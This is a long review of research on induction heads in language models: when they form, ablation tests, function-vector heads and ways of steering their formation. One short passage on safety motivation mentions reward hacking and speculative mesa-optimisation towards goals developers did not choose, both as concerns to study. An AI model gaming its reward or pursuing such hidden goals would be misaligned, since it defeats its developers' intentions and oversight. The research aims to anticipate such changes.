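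Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss falls by about as much as a small model's. The researchers suggested that large models have learned more about the world and so can identify a text from fewer tokens. Further improvement is probably harder from a lower starting loss. For example, if one model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and another's from 2.0 to 1.6, both score 0.4, but the second may need more sophisticated methods to get there. The researchers could not explain why the greater ability and the greater difficulty should cancel out so neatly.

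Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the window. This does not show that induction heads account for the same share at the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over later while the score stays constant. The researchers therefore considered their case stronger for the end of the window than for the end of training.

The models that Kapl and colleagues trained show that the score can vary and that a higher score is not always better. Their grown and looped models had larger token-loss differences than an ordinary model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens, which left more room for improvement. The looped model, which has fewer separate parameters, was still worse than the ordinary one at predicting tokens at the end of the text.

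### What the outputs could have shown alone

Much of the discovery did not require looking inside the network. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah, its senior author, first noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model. He then thought to check which tokens' losses had changed most, which led to the connection with in-context learning. The bump, the jump in the token-loss difference, the turn on the map of predictions and the gains on repeated text can all be measured from the model's outputs. Segerie's objection is therefore partly right, because a team that tracked these measures would have known that models had abruptly become better at copying.

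Kaplan and colleagues had also found in 2020, from outputs alone, that one-layer models do not follow the same scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss) as deeper ones, but this did not show why. Olsson and colleagues called even the lack of a jump in one-layer models "pretty weak evidence" on its own.

The account of the circuit showed which heads were responsible and what a single layer lacked. Someone might have found smeared keys by trial and error, and later architectures do include similar shifts between neighbouring tokens. But without that account, there would have been no particular reason to expect smeared keys to give one-layer models the jump. The ablations also depended on it, because the researchers used the heads' scores on random text to predict which ones should matter.

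Two outside researchers checked parts of the account for the original publication. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research took a previous-token head in a two-layer model and replaced its attention with perfect attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

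### What the researchers hoped for safety

Olsson and colleagues were interested in the sudden change partly because dangerous behaviour might also appear suddenly. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They hoped that studying one abrupt change in detail would yield lessons for others. They also saw the change as a link between individual circuits and the smooth scaling laws that describe whole models, and compared this to how statistical physics connects single particles with temperature and pressure. As a first step, they suggested that one-layer models might depart from the scaling laws because they lack induction heads.

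In-context learning raised a second concern, because it allows a model's behaviour to change after training. Some safety researchers had speculated that it might work by mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own optimisation process, possibly towards goals its developers did not choose. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this, and in small models the main mechanism was a fairly simple form of matching and copying. They had no causal evidence for large models, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about those.

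The prefix-matching scores gave no advance warning of the token-loss difference, because they rose in the same window. Hoogland and colleagues did detect earlier preparations, but by tracing back heads they had identified once the circuit was complete. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from analysing a finished mechanism and then looking for its beginnings in saved checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues knew what to measure because the 2021 study had already reverse-engineered an induction head. There would be no equivalent score for a capability that no one has yet analysed.

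## Whether induction heads explain learning from examples in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, but other researchers soon extended their hypothesis to few-shot accuracy. Testing this broader claim requires giving a model worked examples, interfering with its induction heads and counting how many answers it still gets right.

### Removing a few percent of the heads

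Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did this with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with those heads' average outputs on unrelated text. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

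Some of the tasks had arbitrary rules that the models could only learn from the prompt. In one, the examples labelled a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair of letters, as in "XHXH", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Without examples, the models did no better than chance, about 50%. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the top 1% of heads cut its accuracy to 59.7%, while ablating a random 1% cut it only to 85.9%. Ablating the top 3% cut it to 51.5%, compared with 79.7% for a random 3%.

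For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova calculated how much of the benefit of ten examples was lost when they ablated heads. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 64% of the benefit, compared with 12% for random heads. When it judged the sentiment of film reviews, ablating the top heads removed slightly more than the whole benefit. Detecting hate speech was the only task where the induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

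In another experiment on the arbitrary rules, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt, such as the labels of previous examples. Accuracy mostly fell about as far as it had under ablation, and in InternLM2-20B it usually fell further. They concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but added that disabling one mechanism cannot show whether others also contribute.

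### Function-vector heads

By then, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) had identified another candidate in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*: heads that carry information about which task the examples illustrate. They averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts for a single task, such as giving antonyms, and added up the averages for the most influential heads. The sum, which they called a function vector, is a compact representation of the task, and the heads that supply it are called function-vector heads. Adding the antonym vector to a model's internal state can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

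In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The first was a prefix-matching score, based on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. The second, the function-vector score, took three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that contain correct examples of a task.

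2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with the antonym of "tall". The model can no longer tell what the task is and usually gets the next answer wrong.

3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt again, with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and see how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In symbols, for a head a, a shuffled prompt p̃ and a correct answer y:

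function-vector score = P(y | p̃, with a's output set to its task average) − P(y | p̃)

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on meaningless text, whereas the function-vector score comes from intervening on the behaviour being studied. To avoid circularity, Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the effects of removing them.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by prefix-matching score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, so removing the top 10% of heads by prefix matching would also remove many function-vector heads.

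Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by "ablation with exclusion". They removed induction heads in order from the highest prefix-matching score, skipping any head in the top 2% for function vectors. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for prefix matching. Heads among the strongest on both scores therefore stayed in place in both experiments.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's result. With exclusion, most of that effect disappeared, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, they mattered about equally.

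The token-loss difference showed the reverse pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it fell more when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads than when they removed function-vector heads, although this gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues had their strongest causal evidence in small models. However, their 2022 study used a different method, which removed one head at a time, kept the other heads' attention fixed and made no exclusions.

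### Why the two studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt argued that earlier work had reached a different conclusion because it used the token-loss difference, overlooked the correlation between the two kinds of head, or studied small models. They considered the choice of measure the most important reason. That choice cannot explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy, but overlooking the correlation might.

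Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking experiment does not rule this out, because function-vector heads may also read the labels of earlier examples. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three models from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, and examined heads whose effect on the answer depended on the labels in the examples. Among these, the heads that supported the correct answer gave between 34% and 52% of their attention to those labels. Blocking attention to the labels would disable such a head whether or not it was doing induction.

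The choice of tasks probably matters as well, because copying is much more useful when the answer is already in the prompt. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label was always one of a few words that the examples used. Yin and Steinhardt's average also covers tasks such as translation, where the model has to supply a word that is usually not in the prompt.

Wang's results are also a reason for some caution about removing heads in groups. Among the candidate function-vector heads, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. On one task in a 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.25 nats. Removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29 nats and improved accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing both groups had almost no effect on the average log-probability. The effects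 of induction heads might cancel out in a similar way, so a small effect from removing the whole group does not prove that each head in it has no effect.

### Heads that change their job

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

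One possible explanation is that a head first learns induction, the simpler mechanism, which then helps it develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. Another is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their prefix-matching scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction still hurt accuracy badly. But it does not explain why some function-vector heads had low prefix-matching scores throughout training.

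Induction heads can also change function during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Of all the heads that were induction heads either early in training or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Some of the early heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and stopped contributing to induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, and still contributed to induction. With this much turnover, the fact that a head performed one function before another is weak evidence that the first was necessary for the second.

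### Training a model not to copy

A better test of the stepping-stone idea is to prevent induction heads from developing normally and see what happens to few-shot learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary model for comparison. They called their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

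The model still reads every token, but some tokens no longer count towards its loss. Let x_j be the token at position j. HAPAX drops it from the loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the text, that is, if

(x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some earlier position i

In "Aunt Sally laughed. Then Aunt Sally left", the second "Sally" does not count because "Aunt Sally" has already appeared. Such tokens, which an induction head could predict by copying, made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

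The method arguably penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. If the second "Aunt" were followed by "Mary" instead, "Mary" would still count toward the loss, and training would penalize a model that had copied "Sally". Since copying is penalized when it is wrong and not rewarded when it is right, training discourages repetition. The model's accuracy at repeating natural text did decline during training.

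By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the scores rose gradually instead of suddenly. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. To check whether training on fewer tokens explained these results, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens dropped at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random text correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

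The phase change also disappeared in the HAPAX model. The ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, but the HAPAX model's got worse as training went on. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model showed no jump on these tokens either, and the two models did not differ significantly.

Few-shot learning still worked. The researchers tested 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer itself, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran every task a second time with examples that did not contain the answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

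| Type of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, such as capitalising (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying text or answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
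| All tasks (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Neither overall comparison is quite fair, because the normal test favours a model that copies, and the version with the answer left out of the examples favours one that avoids repeating itself. For example, the sentiment task has only two answers, "positive" and "negative", so when the right one is left out, all five examples carry the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it copied the wrong label, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

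The rows for translation and for word forms and meanings are the most informative. The answer to these tasks is hardly ever in the examples, and both versions of the test give nearly the same result. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary one on both kinds of task, so strong induction heads were not necessary for learning them. In two more pairs of training runs, accuracy with the answer kept out of the examples stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose at about the same time in both models, so weaker induction did not delay the rise.

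Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still hurt few-shot accuracy. Previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of the induction circuit, mattered less than in the ordinary model. Removing the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually.

### The limits of the HAPAX result

HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it, so the result does not show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction. A stricter version also dropped tokens merely similar to those copying would predict, 52.5% of the total. It reduced copying by 89%, but average few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. Translation accuracy improved to 7.9%. Some of the overall drop in accuracy may have come from discarding useful training signal unrelated to copying.

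The main comparison used one run of each kind. The two additional pairs showed the same general pattern, but they used different hardware and a different numerical precision. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. These models are still small and do poorly on many of the tasks, and Şahin and colleagues warn that in-context learning that requires larger models or more complex reasoning could develop differently.

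Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress induction heads directly, with little success. When they penalised attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped copying. When they reset the weights of any head that became a strong induction head, the model formed about three times as many of them.

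*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Chen and colleagues identified the training texts that did most to produce induction heads in small Pythia models, then either removed or repeated them. In-context learning got worse or better along with the heads, which they describe as direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. However, these texts were full of repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code, and could also have taught the models other ways of using context. The retrained models also had at most 160 million parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt had found that induction heads matter about as much as function-vector heads at the lower end of that range.

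### Models that reuse their layers

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion on their ordinary, grown and looped 3-billion-parameter models. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the token-loss difference. When the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one.

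The grown model's greater reliance is probably related to the duplication of its layers, which also duplicates the heads in them. Its 12 strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first round of copying. The grown model also benefited more from examples. With eight worked examples of school maths problems, its accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's. Kapl and colleagues trained only one language model of each kind at each size, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

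Their results also show that the token-loss difference can be misleading. During training, few-shot performance improved in all three models while the token-loss difference declined, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. In the ordinary model, removing 9% of the heads raised the loss on later tokens more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads. The token-loss difference gives the opposite ranking because removing function-vector heads also raises the loss on early tokens, and the subtraction cancels much of the increase.

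### What is left of the 2022 hypothesis

If in-context learning means the token-loss difference, the later experiments mostly support Olsson and colleagues. Tests on larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, gave causal evidence that this score depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. HAPAX showed in a 1-billion-parameter model that the jump in the score depends on learning to copy. But the claim has become less interesting, because there is no jump on tokens that copying cannot predict. Induction heads explain the score largely because it mostly measures copying. It is still unknown whether they account for most of the score in the largest models.

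If in-context learning means few-shot accuracy, the hypothesis that induction heads explain it is wrong as a general claim. Induction heads probably do matter when the answer is already in the prompt. The HAPAX model picked out the first of three listed words with 19.1% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. When the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, function-vector heads matter more, and learning does not require the phase change.

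More of the hypothesis would hold under a broader definition of induction. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also match abstract patterns, and researchers have since found similar heads that don't necessarily copy exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a word. Transferring the outputs of these heads from one translation prompt to another changed the meaning of the answer, while transferring the outputs of function-vector heads could change its language instead. Translation needs both kinds of head, so removing either kind lowers accuracy.

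*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines a possible link between function vectors and "symbolic induction heads", which work on abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Earlier work had found that these heads largely overlap with function-vector heads. In Gemma 2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, adding a function vector for the ABA pattern raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. The vector still raised accuracy to 65% when the symbolic induction heads were disabled, and disabling them made no difference for the pattern ABB. The function vector could therefore replace much of what these heads normally do, which suggests that the two are related. But if "induction head" covers every head that matches and retrieves something abstract, the hypothesis becomes much harder to test, and the prefix-matching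 score on random tokens no longer reliably identifies the heads.

### How the mistake came to light

The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning went beyond what Olsson and colleagues' experiments showed, but it remained popular for about three years. Interpretability researchers contributed to the mistake in 2024, when they ranked heads by prefix matching and removed the top few percent. The results seemed to confirm the claim because the method did not separate induction heads from other heads with similar scores.

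Researchers also relied heavily on interpretability to correct the original claim about induction heads. To compare induction heads with function-vector heads, they needed a way to identify the function-vector heads and remove them selectively. HAPAX does not require access to a model's internals during training, but its rule for dropping tokens is based directly on what induction heads do. Behavioural tests alone could have shown that the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy are distinct, because they can move in opposite directions during training, but not which heads each depends on.

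## Predicting and steering when induction heads form

Induction heads explain less of few-shot learning than researchers once thought, but they are still one of the best-studied examples of a mechanism that forms abruptly during training. Several groups have used induction heads to study why such changes are sudden and whether developers could predict or control them.

### Why the change is sudden

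Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, which start near zero, and the correct output is 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and training changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If b and c are both 0.1, a starts to grow about a hundred times more slowly than it would if they were both 1. b and c also grow slowly for the same reason, so all three barely change for a long time. As they grow, they speed one another up, and the loss suddenly drops. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the loss falls smoothly.

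Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a toy model of this kind to guide experiments on a real circuit. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, then repeated one of them without its label, which the model had to supply. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. For a long time accuracy stayed at about 50%, because the model had learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

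The researchers tested which parts of the circuit had to develop together by "clamping" some of them, which meant supplying their correct activity from the first step of training and letting the model learn the rest. They divided the circuit into a first-layer step, which the previous-token head performs, a matching step, which finds the right place in the sequence, and a copying step, which sends the label to the output.

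| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three steps | Suddenly, over about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | Suddenly, much as before |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Suddenly, over about 75,000 training steps |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Suddenly, over about 50,000 training steps, after a short plateau |
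| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

The drop was sudden whenever the model had to learn at least two steps together, as in the toy model. This is causal evidence, though only for a small network and an artificial task. Copying the token also turned out to be one of the three steps that delay the others. Earlier accounts had treated copying as easy and concentrated on how an induction head finds the right token.

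Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why the sudden drop came later when they used either more characters or more labels. When the model had to learn only one step, more characters slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. They suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

### Simpler solutions come first

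At the 50% accuracy plateau, the model had partly solved the task by learning to ignore labels that were not in the sequence. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied a task with a clearer series of partial solutions. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the models had to work them out from the sequence.

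The best method is to count what came after earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Suppose there are k possible symbols, the current symbol i has had a successor N_i times so far, and that successor was j on c_ij of those occasions. The best estimate is then

probability that j comes next = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

For example, with three possible symbols, if j came next on five of seven occasions, the estimate is 6/10.

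The models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Next they counted how often each symbol had appeared. Finally, they switched abruptly to counting pairs, using what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. This head spreads its attention over all the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, so its output reflects how often each symbol came next.

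Counting single symbols works better than guessing, but it seems to have slowed the models in learning to count pairs. When the researchers changed the training data so that single-symbol counts were useless, the models learned to count pairs sooner, even as measured on the original kind of sequence. A plateau in the loss can therefore mean that a model has learned a simple solution that delays a better one.

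Edelman and colleagues also mathematically analysed how a simplified model trains. They found that the first layer gets a useful training signal only to the extent that the second layer's weights are close to their final values, which fits the clamping experiments. They also predicted from the analysis that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would develop a tendency to look back an odd number of symbols, even though only looking back by one is useful. They then found this tendency in real transformers, where they could not have seen it from a loss curve.

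*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a minimal model to calculate the order in which the steps of an induction head develop. The model reads N pairs of items and labels and must give the label of one item. Its three important parameters correspond closely to the three steps that Singh and colleagues identified. Copying to the output develops first, because even an untrained attention head returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a little of the right label. Matching comes next, because each label's position already carries a weak trace of its item. Attention to the previous position comes last, but develops quickly once the other two are in place.

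The time needed for copying grows in proportion to N, and the time needed for the whole circuit grows in proportion to N². For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes idealised inputs, weights that start at zero and a model in which only these three parameters can change. The order in which the parts form does not seem to carry over to language. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, perhaps because information about the previous token also helps a model with ordinary phrases.

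### A formula for the timing

Researchers had reported induction heads forming after anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens of text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that much of this variation depends on batch size and context size. Batch size (B) is the number of passages a model processes before each update to its weights, and context size (C) is the number of tokens in each passage.

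They trained models with between 50 million and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using many combinations of settings. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and defined emergence as the point where this score began to rise steeply. The formula that fitted best was

tokens at emergence = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

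where T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. If B is 16 and C is 1,024, this gives 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9, or about 46 million tokens. If B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, as in the Pythia models, it gives 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 820 million. (Yin and Steinhardt's figure of about 2 billion tokens for Pythia refers to heads that were already strong, so it does not contradict the formula.)

Larger batches therefore make induction heads form after more tokens but fewer updates. The heads emerge after about 2,800 updates in the first example and about 390 in the second. According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes a model need about 55% more text but 23% fewer updates, because each update is more useful when it draws on more text, but less than twice as useful.

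Across 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was .986, which somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would be strongly correlated even if the predictions of the number of updates were mediocre. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still a good result. The exponents are less certain. The researchers also trained models with six of the settings three times each, and fitting the formula to those models alone gave an exponent for batch size of about 0.53 instead of 0.63.

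Model size made no significant difference, which is surprising because one might expect a larger model to learn such a simple pattern sooner. However, the evidence for models above 350 million parameters comes only from Pythia models, which all share one batch size and one context size, and there is no evidence for models above 7 billion parameters.

The formula may also fail for long contexts. A longer context provides more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads formed later again at the largest context sizes. They suggested that this difficulty might eventually outweigh the benefits, but had not established that it caused the delay. Their explanation would reconcile the result with the minimal model, in which a longer context delays the circuit. That model always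 has exactly one matching item, so a longer context makes the match harder to find without adding repetition.

### The role of repeated word pairs

Training settings such as batch and context size affect when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where more than 95% of the passages contained no repeated pair of tokens. They then kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of passages with a repeated pair. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they emerged.

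The researchers separated two properties of a text to study repetition more precisely. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Reliability is how often these repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

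The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of real web pages, varying how often tokens repeated (frequency) and how often a repeated token had the same successor as before (reliability). Reliability had more than twice as much influence as frequency. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 0.3. When reliability was only 0.1, they never formed, even if nine tokens in ten were repeats. This makes sense because an induction head copies the earlier successor, which is a bad strategy if the copy is usually wrong.

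Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated fully synthetic text by sampling each token independently of the one before, then imposed a high rate of repeated pairs. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, yet some models became good at copying. The researchers could not explain this and suggested that these models might copy by a different mechanism.

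### Did the formula need knowledge of the circuit?

Researchers could have found a similar formula without looking inside a transformer. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, which can be measured from their outputs alone. This equation predicted held-out models about as well as the one based on prefix matching, explaining 79% to 94% of the variation in the number of updates. Again, model size made no significant difference.

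The internal score does rise earlier than accuracy. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the fitted equations put the rise in prefix matching at about 46 million tokens and the rise in accuracy at about 150 million. Most of this apparent early warning comes from using accuracy as the behavioural measure. Accuracy does not improve until the right token becomes the model's first choice, so a model that has moved it from 50,000th place to second still scores zero. The right token's average rank, another purely behavioural measure, changes at about 56 million tokens according to its fitted equation.

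Knowledge of the circuit was more useful for choosing what to vary. An induction head relies on a repeated token being followed by the same token as before, so it makes sense to vary how reliably that happens separately from how often tokens repeat. Someone studying only copying accuracy might also have thought of this, but knowing the mechanism makes it an obvious test.

The formula does not imply that developers should make induction heads form as early as possible. With the context size fixed at 1,024, the final loss on new text was lowest at a batch size of 64. With larger batches, the heads formed after slightly fewer updates, but the models were worse after the same billion tokens. The timing of induction heads may help developers choose settings, but they still need to measure the loss.

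### Reweighting the training data

Experiments with smeared keys had already shown that changing a model's architecture can make induction heads form earlier. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control their formation through the training data. They choose a structure and calculate which data would produce it. They describe this as the reverse of interpretability, in which researchers try to find out what structure a model has learned from its data.

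The calculation uses susceptibilities, which estimate how sensitive each part of a model is to each token in the training data. Roughly speaking, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights of one attention head in a trained model, favouring changes that do little harm to the model's predictions. They record how each change affects the average loss and the loss on a particular token. They then use the way these two effects vary together to estimate how the head would respond if that token counted for slightly more in training, without retraining the model.

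Wang and Murfet used the two-layer model with 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. It has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. They applied principal component analysis to these susceptibilities. The second component separated repeated word pairs from other tokens, and it separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest of the model. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each weighting.

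When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When the tokens had two or four times their normal weight, the heads formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with the highest weight often had three.

This is good evidence that the circuit depends on these tokens, but it is less clear that susceptibilities are the best way to find them. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with reweighting every repeated pair. HAPAX used a simple rule of that kind to suppress copying in a model more than 300 times as large. Calculating the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, although the researchers expect this ratio to be lower for larger models. They also needed a finished model that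 already contained the circuit, so they could not have used the method to predict a mechanism that had never appeared before.

The changes had side effects. The model with the normal weighting had the lowest loss on ordinary text, and the model with the suppressed circuit had the highest. Suppression also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

A second experiment better illustrates what the method might offer when no simple rule is available. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data were compatible with two rules, checking the nesting properly or just checking that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. To tell which rule a model had learned, they tested it on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Models trained on the original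 data averaged 31% accuracy on this test. The researchers then used susceptibilities to find training examples that should make proper nesting harder to learn, and added more of them. All 100 models trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding a different kind of example raised it to 49.7%. The researchers had meant these examples to make the counting solution more complex, but they made proper nesting simpler instead.

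### Adding text to copy

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether encouraging induction heads makes a language model better at few-shot learning. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise is 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order. One variant reverses the second copy, and another chooses the direction at random. The chance of an exercise appearing before each ordinary text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

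They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, three times for each variant. Total computation was the same with and without the copying exercises, so the models given the exercises trained on less natural text. This is a fair comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, but any loss of performance could come from the missing text instead of the exercises.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this mainly for the two smaller model sizes. In those models, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network, and slightly more heads showed some induction. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 such heads, compared with six in the best Bi-Induct model. They examined only finished models, so their results do not show whether the exercises made induction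 heads form earlier in training.

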